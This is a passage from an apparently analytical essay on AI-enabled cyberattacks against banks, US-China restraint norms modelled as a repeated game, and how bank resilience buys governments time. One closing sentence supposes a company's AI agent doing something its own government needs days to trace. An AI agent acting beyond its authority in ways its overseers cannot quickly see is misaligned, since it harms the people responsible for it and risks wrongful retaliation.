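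Defenders also benefit from early access to the strongest models, but rivals are unlikely to share it. If American export controls can keep some of Anthropic's models from European institutions, Chinese banks are even less likely to get them. ThePrint reports that Washington worries about a future Chinese model that matches Anthropic's Mythos and can carry out cyberattacks. Washington is unlikely to help Chinese banks obtain an equivalent for defence, because the same model can be used to attack. Chinese banks could use Chinese models instead, and when an American bank finds a flaw in software that both countries use, the patch protects both.

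### Does a stronger bank need a norm?

North Korea and criminal gangs would ignore the norm, so resilience has to replace it against them. Between the United States and China, a promise holds in the repeated game if each government values the rival's restraint, which it expects to lose by attacking, more than the gain from an attack. Better backups at the rival's banks reduce that gain, but better backups at home also reduce the value of the rival's restraint, because an attack would hurt less. If both fell by half, an attack would do less damage, but the temptation to break the promise would be just as strong.

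If only one country makes its banks more resilient, an attack could become more likely. In the case with a large gain and few false alarms, the promise holds when restraint is worth 10 per round. If one country protects its banks so well that restraint is worth only 7 to it, its expected loss from attacking falls from 15.5 to 10.9. That is less than the gain of 12, so it would attack a rival whose banks are still weak. The first crisis of the nuclear war game showed a similar pattern. Both countries' banks are therefore safer if their defences improve at a similar pace, which is a reason to share patches and recovery methods even with a rival.

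Resilience helps the norm most by giving governments time. A government whose largest bank has stopped making payments may have to accuse someone by evening. If the bank can restore its balances from a data vault and process urgent payments by hand, the government can spend two weeks checking whether the attacker used servers in another country to frame it. That would make mistaken accusations less likely. It would also give the incident channel time to work. An innocent government that needs three days to find out what one of its companies' AI agents has done could still answer before its rival retaliated.
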